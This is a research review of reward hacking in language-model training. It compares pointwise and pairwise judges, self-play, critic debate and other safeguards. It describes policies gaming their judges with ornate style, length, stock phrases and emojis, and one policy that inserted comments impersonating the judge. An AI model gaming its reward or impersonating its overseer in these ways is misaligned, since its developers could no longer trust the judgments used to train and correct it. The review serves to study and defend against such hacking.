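Style improved almost to the maximum while content got worse, as one would expect if the policies had learned to impress the judge with style. Policies trained on comparisons without the reward for variety lost 0.30 points of content, half as much as policies trained on scores. This suggests less hacking, but the pairwise method also gave longer winning answers a smaller reward, which could explain some of the difference. With the reward for variety, the advantage nearly disappeared.

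The pattern didn't hold for every model. The content score of a 0.6-billion-parameter model rose from 1.79 to 2.99 with GRPO, but only to 2.25 with comparisons and the reward for variety.

The paper names neither the training judge nor the model that gave these ratings, so the two may not be independent. A separate reward model, trained by others to assess role-play, rated multi-turn conversations from 1 to 5 and scored the full method 0.02 to 0.18 points above GRPO, depending on policy size. In two examples that Cao and colleagues present as successes, the policy trained on comparisons gives answers that are many times longer than GRPO's and repeat the same phrases, despite the smaller reward for long answers.

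For creative writing, Jia and colleagues compare each answer with one random opponent and give a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. An answer with a win rate of w gets an average reward of 2w − 1, so the method favours the same answers as a win rate but adds noise from the choice of opponent. Zhang and colleagues criticise this reward as too coarse.

### Ignoring close comparisons

Plain win rates count a narrow win the same as a clear one. *ReinDriveGen* instead counts a win only when its pairwise judge prefers one picture of a vehicle with more than 85% confidence, so neither of two nearly equal pictures gets credit. A small bias in the judge is then much less likely to decide a comparison between similar pictures, although it can still push the judge's confidence over the threshold.

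The study compared pairwise and pointwise judges by varying the judge's input, not the reward. The pairwise judge was 95% accurate and the pointwise judge 91%. To make the training pairs, the team had the video generator produce two versions of a scene, one with less guidance, so they knew in advance which should look better. The higher accuracy shows that the pairwise judge was better at recognising the damage caused by reduced guidance.

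To track progress, the team had the same pairwise judge compare the policy's videos with the starting model's. The scores rose steadily over 500 training steps, and the example images also improved. But reward hacking would also raise the training judge's scores, so the increase doesn't show whether the threshold prevented any hacking.

Cao and colleagues ignore close comparisons in another way. They have the judge compare each pair in both orders, and if the verdicts disagree, they train on neither answer. This removes many of the comparisons that position bias would have decided, but not those decided by a consistent preference for ornate language.

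## Does a pairwise judge stay reliable as the policy changes?

Developers usually fit a judge to comparisons between answers from one version of a policy, then train the policy until it writes quite different answers. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a pairwise judge should stay more reliable than a scalar reward model as the policy changes. The score that best fits an answer depends on which other answers it was compared with in the training data, while the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on A and B.

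### How the training pairs shape a scalar reward

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. People prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, but they prefer C to A 60% of the time. If the data contain only A–B and B–C pairs, the Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly with a score gap of log 9, or 2.20, for each pair. The gap between A and C is then 4.39, so the model predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, although people prefer A only 40% of the time.

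Adding A–C pairs changes all the scores, because no three scores can match all three preferences. Only the gaps between scores matter, so the table fixes B's score at 0 and shows the best-fitting scores for pairs from different sources.

| Source of the pairs | Share of pairs that are A–C | Score of A | Score of C | Predicted: A beats B | Predicted: A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C pairs only | 0% | +2.20 | −2.20 | 90% | 98.8% |
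| Policy writes B 90% of the time, A and C 5% each | 3% | +1.88 | −1.88 | 87% | 98% |
| Policy writes all three equally often | 33% | +0.42 | −0.42 | 60% | 70% |
| Policy writes B 1/9 of the time, A and C 4/9 each | 67% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Policy writes B 4% of the time, A and C 48% each | 86% | −0.13 | +0.13 | 47% | 44% |
| True preferences | | | | 90% | 40% |

A scalar model fitted to the early policy, which mostly writes B, ranks A first and C last. A model fitted to the final policy ranks C first and A last, although people's preferences haven't changed. The extra A–C pairs improve the prediction for A against C but reverse the initially correct prediction for A against B.

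Munos and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the policy that produced the pairs, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular answer. A actually wins 90% of its comparisons with B and 40% with C, which averages 65% when the policy writes all three answers equally often. The fitted model predicts 60% and 70%, which also average 65%. Munos and colleagues also prove that if no set of scores can express the preferences exactly, changing the policy that supplies the pairs can change the gaps between the scores.

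Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain the same effect through the training loss. Bradley-Terry training minimises the mismatch between true and predicted preferences, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. It therefore favours accuracy on common pairs over accuracy on rare ones, and pairs that were rare in the data can become common as the policy is trained.

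At least one experiment has found that the ranking learned through Bradley-Terry training depends on how the pairs are drawn. If a developer draws pairs uniformly, the training should rank the alternatives by their average chance of winning. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), most of the candidates came from the model's own predictions, and the ranking departed from that order in 107 of 153 conditions. The study trained models to predict outcomes, not to score written answers, so its figure doesn't show how often the problem arises in ordinary preference data.

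### What an ideal pairwise model avoids

A pairwise model can learn a separate probability for every pair. In the example, A–C comparisons would teach it that A beats C 40% of the time without changing its predictions for the other two pairs. Munos and colleagues expect this to help developers who alternate between collecting comparisons and training the policy, because they could keep adding new data to the same pairwise model, whereas they would have to completely retrain a scalar model in each round.

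The theoretical guarantee is weaker for pairs that are missing from the data. If the data contain only A–B and B–C comparisons, a pairwise model's prediction for A against C doesn't affect the training loss. The model might predict 40%, or it might make the same mistake as the scalar model. The ideal pairwise model is independent of the policy only for pairs the policy has some chance of producing, and only with enough data to learn each of them. Munos and colleagues concede that with approximate models or finite data, a learned pairwise model may depend on where the data came from.

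### When does the advantage disappear?

If people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, a scalar model loses nothing by using one score per answer. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then recovers the true preference for every pair that the data cover, however often each pair appears. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) similarly shows that, under ideal conditions, a model that learns a margin for each pair learns the difference between two scores and leads to the same best policy as a scalar model.

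Preferences can depart from the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. If A beat C 92% of the time in the example, the three answers would have a clear order, but the scalar model fitted to the other two pairs would still predict 98.8%. That error is much less harmful, because the model would still choose the right winner. The intransitivity that Tripathi and colleagues measured may be partly noise, so we can't tell from it how often a scalar model would get the order wrong.

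A pairwise model's flexibility also means it has more to learn. For 1,000 possible answers, a scalar model has to learn 999 gaps between scores, while an unrestricted pairwise model has to learn 499,500 probabilities. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) analyzes a simple case in which every answer has a true score and annotators compare each pair the same number of times. The scalar method combines all the comparisons that involve an answer, while the pairwise method estimates each pair alone. The upper bound on the largest error is greater for the pairwise method, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of answers.

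With 100 possible answers and 100 annotations per pair, their formulas give upper bounds, at 95% confidence, on the largest error in any estimate: about 4 percentage points for the scalar method and 25 for the pairwise one. The actual errors may be smaller. A real pairwise judge is a neural network that applies what it learns about one pair to similar pairs, so its disadvantage should be smaller, and on ordinary text it may have none. Munos and colleagues trained both kinds of model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The pairwise model reached about 78% accuracy on test pairs and the scalar model about 76%.

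The harder problem is text unlike anything in the training data. A scalar model scores one unfamiliar answer at a time, while a pairwise judge compares two answers, both of which may be unfamiliar once the policy has changed. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch et al., 2025) describes both reward models and pairwise preference models as unreliable outside their training data.

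The theory of Munos and colleagues doesn't address this second source of error, which may be the more important one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton took every label from a scalar gold judge, so a single score per answer could have ranked every pair correctly. Their reward models still failed under optimisation, so the failure didn't come from preferences that a scalar model can't express. A pairwise judge would have needed some advantage other than the ability to express such preferences to do better there.

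### Training a policy that nothing beats

Munos and colleagues combine their pairwise model with a different goal for the policy. When preferences go in circles, no answer is best against every other answer, so they look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

π* = the policy π that maximises its lowest win rate against any policy π′

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can improve its chances by switching policies. In the example, a scalar model fitted to equal numbers of all three pairs scores A highest, so a policy trained on it would always write A. A rival that always wrote C would beat that policy 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy writes A and C 4/9 of the time each and B 1/9 of the time, and any answer wins half its comparisons against it.

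The same mixture appears in the fourth row of the table above. Every answer wins half the time against this policy. Because the fitted scores reproduce average win rates, a scalar model fitted to the policy's answers gives them all the same score, as that row shows.

One way to look for such a policy is self-play, in which the policy competes against its own answers. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that this needs only one policy, because the two sides of the game are interchangeable. At each step, an answer's reward is its win rate against samples from the current policy, much like the within-group win rates that Wang and colleagues use for images.

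Self-play can cycle between responses before it settles. A policy that mostly writes B learns to write A, which beats B. Once A is common, C wins more often than A, so the policy moves towards C, and then B starts to win again. The proof by Swamy and colleagues therefore applies to the average of all the policies in the run, since the final policy might be at any point in the cycle.

Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, which avoids this problem by making the opponent a mixture of the current policy and the starting model. They prove that, with a KL penalty of strength τ, the current policy after T steps is within 8/(τ²(T + 1)) nats of the equilibrium of the penalised game. In their experiments, τ was 0.008 and training lasted 10,000 steps, which would give a bound of 12.5 nats, too loose to be of much use. The proof also assumes exact updates to a table of probabilities, not gradient steps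 on a neural network.

Maximizing the average score and maximizing the win rate can favor different policies even when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers whose scores are 0, 0.69 and 2.20, where the policy must write the worst answer twice as often as the best. Mixing the worst and best answers in that ratio gives an average score of 0.73, which is higher than the 0.69 from always writing the middle answer. But the middle answer wins 50.5% of comparisons with that mixture. A strong KL penalty can impose a similar restriction on the policy.

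None of this corrects a faulty judge. The judge's verdicts define the equilibrium, so if a trick makes the judge prefer an answer to every honest alternative, the equilibrium policy always uses that trick.

### Does a moving opponent make an exploit stop paying?

A developer can train the policy against a fixed opponent, such as the starting model, or against its own changing answers. Suppose a trick makes an answer beat an equally good honest answer 80% of the time, and two answers that both use it are equally likely to win. These are the win rates:

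| Opponents | Answer with the trick | Answer without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, honest reference | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Policy's own answers, none using the trick | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Policy's own answers, half using it | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Policy's own answers, all using it | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

Once every answer in self-play uses the trick, each wins half its comparisons, so the trick no longer raises the policy's win rate. But the reward doesn't push the policy to drop it, because an answer without it would win only 20% of the time. If one answer in a GRPO group of eight left it out, that answer's advantage would be −2.65. Self-play doesn't discourage the policy from learning the trick either, because using it raises an answer's win rate by 30 percentage points at every stage, the same as against a fixed opponent.

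A policy can keep using a trick like this after it stops winning many comparisons. One policy that Raychev and colleagues trained began nearly all its stories with the same line. When both stories in a comparison have the line, it gives neither an advantage, but a judge that favoured it would still penalise a story that dropped it. The study doesn't establish whether this happened.

Once the policy has learned a trick that the judge rewards, real improvement raises its win rate more in self-play than against a reference that doesn't use the trick. Suppose the policy's answers improve by 1 point on the Bradley-Terry scale. Against opponents that use the same trick, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73%. Against the reference, it rises only from 80% to 92%, or from 99% to 99.6% if the trick already won 99% of those comparisons. If the judge gives verdicts instead of probabilities, differences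 that small would be hard to detect in a few samples.

The same property can also cause escalation. If a stronger version of the trick beats a weaker one, as darker images may have done in the experiments with image generators, training a policy to compete with itself always rewards pushing the trick further.

Changing the opponent during training helps most against tricks that exploit one opponent's habits. Suppose the starting model ends every answer with an offer of further help, and the policy learns to write that such offers indicate a poor answer. This claim might help the policy win many comparisons with the starting model but help little against a policy that has stopped making the offers.

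Formenti and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained a policy to write answers that made five pairwise models disagree about a comparison. In one run, the opponent policy, which wrote the competing answers, learned to resist these attempts, and in another it stayed fixed. The team then tested both trained policies on instructions that a program could check. The policy trained against the opponent that kept learning followed all the instructions in 35.1% of prompts, compared with 28.3% for the policy trained against the fixed one. Both were rewarded for causing disagreement and not for winning, so the result is only indirect evidence about ordinary training.

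### What happened when policies learned to summarise

Munos and colleagues tested their methods on Reddit summaries. They trained one policy with the scalar reward model and the others with the pairwise model, against different opponents. The gold judge was PaLM 2 Large, a much larger model that was not used in training. The table shows how often each pairwise-trained policy beat the scalar-trained one, according to the pairwise model and the gold judge. The pairwise model's figures include a KL adjustment.

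| Opponent in pairwise training | Training judge | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Mixture, 12.5% weight on the starting model | 76.9% | 59.8% |
| Mixture, 50% weight on the starting model | 66.1% | 50.1% |
| Mixture, 75% weight on the starting model | 34.0% | 28.4% |
| Starting model only | 16.7% | 14.8% |

The training judge strongly preferred the self-play policy to the scalar-trained policy, but PaLM 2 rated the two about equal. Some of that gap probably reflects reward hacking, or at least preferences of the training judge that PaLM 2 doesn't share. The self-play policy was trained on this judge's judgments, while the scalar-trained policy was trained using a different model.

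The training judge's figures include a KL penalty for how far each policy has moved from the starting model, which accounts for another part of the gap. If the scalar-trained policy had moved 10 nats further than the self-play policy, that difference alone would have added 8 percentage points to the self-play policy's figure.

Training against a moving opponent clearly produced better policies than training against a fixed one. Munos and colleagues suggest that the policy trained only against the starting model was "preference hacking", meaning that it overfitted to the judge's verdicts against that one opponent. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. Such a policy should have done exceptionally well against the starting model according to the training judge, but it scored 93.3%, compared with 98.1% for self-play, even though it had trained on that very comparison. More likely, it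 soon won most of its comparisons, so the reward no longer distinguished well between its answers.

The best pairwise-trained policy, which trained against a mixture with a small weight on the starting model, beat the scalar-trained policy 59.8% of the time according to PaLM 2. This is encouraging for pairwise training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the judge. The pairwise model was slightly more accurate than the scalar one, the two methods used different KL penalties, and the team picked the best of several training opponents. Munos and colleagues say that a fair comparison is difficult and that they didn't aim to show that either approach was better.

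### More recent tests with outside judges

Formenti and colleagues trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash compare their answers to 500 new ones. One policy learned, through Nash-MD, to win comparisons under a pairwise model. Another learned only to write answers that five pairwise models agreed about, whether or not they preferred them. The second policy beat the first 54.9% of the time, so by DeepSeek's judgment, training to win under the pairwise model worked no better than training to avoid comparisons on which such models were uncertain. None of the policies trained on a scalar reward, so we can't tell from this experiment whether one that did would have done worse.

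The 2026 paper *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* also compares two ways of training on a pairwise judge. The judge is PairRM, which scores each summary in light of the one it is compared with, and three language models from different families evaluate the results. A training method that allows for errors in the judge's preferences beat plain Nash-MD in five of six configurations. This suggests that plain Nash-MD relied partly on preferences peculiar to PairRM, although the test again had no scalar model for comparison.

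Training on the policy's own answers doesn't reliably prevent overoptimisation. Raychev and colleagues trained their story-writing policies this way and still saw gold ratings fall, though they don't claim that people would have seen the same decline. In a preliminary test with known correct answers, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that policies hacked a judge faster when it chose between two of their own solutions than when it read only one.

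### Has anyone measured the predicted robustness?

Formenti and colleagues come closest to measuring how a pairwise judge's accuracy changes with the policy. They trained their five pairwise models on answers from a public dataset and compared the models' average verdict with that of a language model used as the gold judge. The table shows how often the two verdicts differed on which answer was better.

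| Source of the answers | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Held-out answers from the dataset | 24.3% |
| Small policies before training | 34.3% |
| The same policies after training to cause disagreement | 19.4% |

The error rate depended on which policy wrote the answers, but it didn't simply rise as the policies changed. Two answers from the same untrained policy may often be nearly equal in quality and so harder to compare. Training may have made the differences larger and easier to judge. This is consistent with the theory, which says only that the correct preference for a given pair stays the same, so some policies can still produce harder pairs than others. Accuracy on the original dataset was therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a policy's own answers.

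Swamy and colleagues provide some evidence for the other half of the prediction, that a scalar model needs regular refitting. They trained policies on simulated control tasks, such as moving a robot's limbs, and updated the scalar model as new comparisons came in. When they froze the scalar model partway through training, performance consistently declined. Training against a frequently updated scalar model resembles self-play, because each new fit estimates how often an answer beats the current policy's answers. In theory, a pairwise judge should therefore have the largest advantage when developers train a judge once and leave it unchanged.

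Their results also show that a scalar model can help when preferences are noisy. When the team reversed some preferences at random, self-play did noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because a fitted scalar model averages out part of the noise. But with circular preferences among three options, self-play found almost exactly the right mixture, while the policy trained on a scalar model usually settled on one option. Self-play in these experiments used the true preferences directly, so there was no learned pairwise judge for a policy to exploit.

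These studies therefore don't test the prediction that a learned pairwise judge stays accurate for longer than a scalar one. A direct test would train both judges on the same comparisons, freeze them, and have a gold judge label new pairs from the policy at regular intervals. Both judges would then assess those same pairs, so that neither had an easier test. Munos and colleagues had both kinds of judge and policies trained on each, but measured the judges' accuracy only on the original human-labelled summaries.

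## How can training be protected when either kind of judge can be gamed?

Policies have learned to exploit both pointwise and pairwise judges, so choosing one over the other isn't enough protection. Some remedies improve the judge. Judging each pair in both orders offsets position bias, PREPAIR makes weaker judges less superficial, and reasoning before the verdict sometimes helps. But the policy can still exploit any remaining weaknesses. Developers can also add a check that the policy isn't trained to satisfy, or keep changing the reward so that a trick stops working.

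### A second judge for evaluation

Nie and colleagues trained Meta's chat characters on a pointwise model's scores, then used both that model and a pairwise model to compare each new version with the previous one. If a new version exploits a quirk of the pointwise model, its win rate should rise much more under that model than under the pairwise one. For example, a version that wins 68% of comparisons under the pointwise model but 51% under the pairwise model would need further checks before release.

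This check can only reveal errors that the two models don't share. Both started from Llama 3.1 70B and learned from the same preference data. If annotators had tended to choose answers with more emojis, both models would probably have learned to prefer emojis, and both would have favoured a version that overused them.

Suppose each judge wrongly approves a share p of bad versions, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The chance that both approve a bad version is

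p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each judge approves 20% of bad versions, both approve 4% of them when their errors are independent, 12% when the correlation is 0.5, and 20% when they always make the same mistakes. Using a different base model for the second judge should lower the correlation, but judges from different families still shared many mistakes in Zhou's experiments.

The clearest case of hacking that Nie and colleagues describe showed up in a comparison between two sources of conversations, not between two kinds of judge. According to the reward model, version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. In a week-long trial, users engaged about as regularly as before, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the policy had overfitted to the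 reward model.

The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates, or any win rate above 65%, as a warning sign. The next three versions stayed within that limit, and engagement rose again. Those versions also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence for the exact threshold. Engagement also measures how much people use a product, not how good its answers are.

Some changes in style don't come from the judge. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, yet the policy's average number of emojis per answer rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the policy copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

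### A critic that attacks the answer

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a different outside check in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A critic argues that each answer is wrong, and the judge reads both the answer and the critique. The judge weighs an answer against a critique rather than against another answer, so this is not a test of pairwise judging.

The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, both solved competition-style maths problems and wrote the critiques. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed and voted eight times on whether the solution's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes that favoured the solution, and the critic's was 1 − r. In the baseline, the judge also voted eight times but saw no critique. The team used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a third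 run that rewarded the policy for matching them.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by about two points, which is 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. It was more useful later in training, when accuracy stayed close to its peak with the critic but fell under the baseline. A developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is valuable even if that peak is only slightly higher.

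The judge also stayed accurate for much longer with the critic, as measured by its Matthews correlation coefficient, which remained stable while the baseline's declined steadily. The coefficient is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance. Unlike with plain accuracy, a judge can't score well on it by approving nearly everything when most answers are correct.

Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy trained with a critic did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

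The critic could hack the judge too. In early experiments without word limits, critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The team then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critiques that exceeded them. They think the critic would probably hack the judge by default without such restrictions. But a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle mistake. Instructing the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction.

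The team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and misreadings, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver write a rebuttal brought accuracy back almost to the level the stronger judge reached with one critique. A rebuttal didn't help when the judge was stronger.

In the team's preliminary test of pairwise judging, the policy hacked the judge faster than in the baseline, even when both used the same number of votes. This may be because a rival solution doesn't comment on the first solution and may contain the same fault, whereas a critic sees the solution and is rewarded for exposing its faults. The experiments don't isolate this cause, but they suggest that the critic has to keep learning, since fixed critics did no better than the baseline.

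The main comparison pooled four runs with a critic and three without, all on maths problems with a single correct answer. The method might work less well for essays or advice, where the judge can't easily check whether an objection is sound.

### Training on pairs, judging single answers

Pairs can also help train a judge that later evaluates one answer at a time. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) start with answers labelled as meeting or failing a criterion, such as factual correctness. For each answer, a language model writes another answer to the same question that should get the opposite label. A second model compares the two in both orders, and the team keeps the pair only if both verdicts match the intended labels.

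Ordinary labelled answers differ in topic, length and tone, so a judge may learn to rely on the wrong feature. In an ideal pair, the two answers differ only in the feature that decides the label. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on both single answers and pairs, then tested it on single answers. The scores below are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives both labels equal weight, averaged over six criteria.

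| Training data | Score on single answers |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Two separately trained judges, merged | 86.6 |
| Single answers and pairs together | 90.4 |

Adding pairs raised the average by 2.5 points, with gains of about 1 to 5 points on individual criteria, but it also roughly doubled the number of training examples. Zangooei and colleagues don't report what happens if the newly written answers are added as ordinary single examples, so the benefit may come from the extra answers rather than the comparison. In the test of correctness, the same question could appear in both the training and test data with different answers. A newly written answer could then resemble one in the test set, which might inflate the correctness gain.

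The pairs also may not isolate the criterion as well as intended. In the paper's printed example, one answer gives advice on pickpocketing and the other refuses, but the refusal is also longer and more formal.

The team did not train a policy against the judge or attack it, so the judge's better accuracy on ordinary answers is encouraging but doesn't show that it is harder to exploit.

### Changing what earns the reward

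With a fixed checklist, the policy trains against the same items throughout. General items such as "well organised" also recur across prompts, so a shortcut that satisfies one of them earns reward repeatedly. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves a random part of the checklist out of the reward at each training step. The remaining items are the same for every answer in a GRPO group, so the rewards stay comparable.

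They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, marked one answer at a time. Every 20 steps, a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assessed the policy on separate benchmarks. These are the gold scores for the largest policy, in per cent:

| Share of items left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
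|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out checklist items slowed the decline in the gold score but didn't stop it. In science, the score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with half the items missing, and 21.5 points with the full checklist. The late gains for smaller policies ranged from 0 to 5.3 points. Removing 60% of the items made the largest policy slightly worse in medicine, perhaps because too few remained to describe a good answer.

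Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single item, and another leads by 1 point on each of four items. If every item has a 50% chance of staying, both answers have an average lead of 2 points. But the first answer's lead is always 0 or 4, while the second's is between 1 and 3 in 14 of 16 cases. A trick that satisfies only one item therefore earns a noisier reward, which may slow its spread, but the average reward is no smaller. This would explain why hacking slowed without disappearing, though Yang and colleagues offer it as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

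If a checklist states the same requirement several times, removing one copy leaves the others in place. The team's second method, Block Dropout, removes similarly worded items together. It raised late gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the two subjects and three policy sizes, though nearly every setting had only one training run. A developer could vary a pairwise judge's criteria in the same way, but the team didn't test any pairwise judges, so these results don't show whether that would help.

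### Stopping early or staying close to the start

Stopping at the right moment would have achieved much of the same benefit. In the medical runs, the best gold score was 31.2 with the full checklist and 31.5 with half of it. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score kept climbing to 72% after the policy's gold score peaked at around step 240. A developer needs an independent judge to notice the peak, and even that judge can fail if the policy learns to deceive it, as happened to Liu and colleagues.

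Developers can also stop training when an automatic detector flags reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tested this while training Llama 2 7B against a standard reward model. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, stopping this way worked better than adding a KL penalty.

A KL penalty doesn't require anyone to find the point where true quality peaks. But as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues, it only limits the damage from a flawed reward and doesn't repair the reward. The evidence that it helps is weak, since neither Gao, Schulman and Hilton nor Liu and colleagues found a clear benefit.

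Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on sharp changes in the reward:

objective = average reward − γ × (size of the reward's gradient)²

The gradient measures how steeply the average reward changes when the policy changes slightly, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty should help because many tricks depend on exact details, such as a particular format, and so form narrow peaks in the reward. In one experiment, a small policy learned school maths from an LLM judge that had the correct answers. The gradient grew as the policy began to hack the judge and its real accuracy collapsed, and the penalty prevented this. It also produced better policies than a KL penalty when the judge was a trained reward model. But the theory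 doesn't cover broad regions where the judge is consistently wrong, so the penalty might not correct a general preference for long answers.

### Refreshing the judge

Judges can go out of date quickly. One of the pointwise models that Nie and colleagues trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the preferences in that month's batch, but only 57.5% of those collected in December. A model retrained with the December data predicted 74.2%. On December conversations between annotators and the characters, the old model was right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the new one 66.9%. The product and its users had changed by then, as well as the policy.

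Updating the judge throughout training can prevent a collapse when a program can check some of the answers. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths against a judge that read one solution and the correct answer. With a fixed judge, average accuracy fell from 54.9% to 38.9%, despite a small KL penalty. Updating the judge at each step instead raised accuracy to 58.0%. Each update used a solution that a program had confirmed as correct and a version of it that a language model had altered to make it wrong.

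The judge's accuracy on a fixed test stayed near 89.7% throughout, so that test would not have shown the benefit of updating the judge. But a policy rewarded by the program alone reached 57.5%, almost as high, so the method works best where a learned judge is least needed.

For open-ended tasks, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the scalar reward model alone and correct its scores. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's answers and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can then add a penalty for one of them. A smaller model checks every new answer for all the habits on the current list:

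reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

| Reward | Counselling, peak | Counselling, late in training | Stories, peak | Stories, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The scores come from separate benchmarks for each task. The penalties raised the peak score and slowed the decline that followed, so early stopping alone could not have matched them. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

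The team also retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered, but policies still hacked it. Retraining once gives the policy a new fixed target that it can learn to exploit. Bukharin and colleagues had more success with a similar approach, but their attack examples only delayed the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that even when the judge changes along with the policy, the two may settle into a less visible form of hacking, so developers still need an outside measure of quality.

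### The cost in judge calls

The protections add the following to the judge calls that training already needs:

| Protection | Additional judge calls |
|---|---|
| Pairwise judge used only in evaluation | One per test prompt, or two in both orders |
| Critic | None per solution, but about half the training batch goes to critiques |
| Pairs for training a pointwise judge | At least two per pair, once |
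| Random checklist items | None |
| Changing penalties | One per answer, plus a larger model's review every five steps |
| KL penalty | None |
| Early stopping with a gold judge | One gold call per test answer at each check |
| Judge updated at every step | None, but the judge needs training and another model must write wrong solutions |

A pairwise judge needs far fewer calls as an occasional check than as the source of the reward. Comparing two versions of a policy on 1,000 prompts takes 1,000 calls, or 2,000 if each pair is judged in both orders. Computing rewards by comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28 calls per prompt, or 28,000 for 1,000 prompts.

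The critic adds more overhead than the table shows. The judge votes eight times per solution with or without a critique, so a group of eight solutions needs 64 votes. But only about half the batch trains the solver, so training it on the same number of solutions takes about twice as many votes. The policy also has to write the critiques, and the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

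Zangooei and colleagues kept 3,142 pairs for their six judges. The second model had to run at least 6,284 checks on those pairs, plus the checks on pairs that were rejected. After that, each judge takes no more compute to run than any other pointwise judge of its size.

The gold judge can be the largest expense. Yang and colleagues put its price per call at 20 times that of their training judge. Checking 1,000 medical answers every 20 steps takes about 30,000 gold calls over 600 steps, which cost roughly as much as 600,000 calls to the training judge. Checking fewer answers or less often would cost less, but a developer might then miss the peak.
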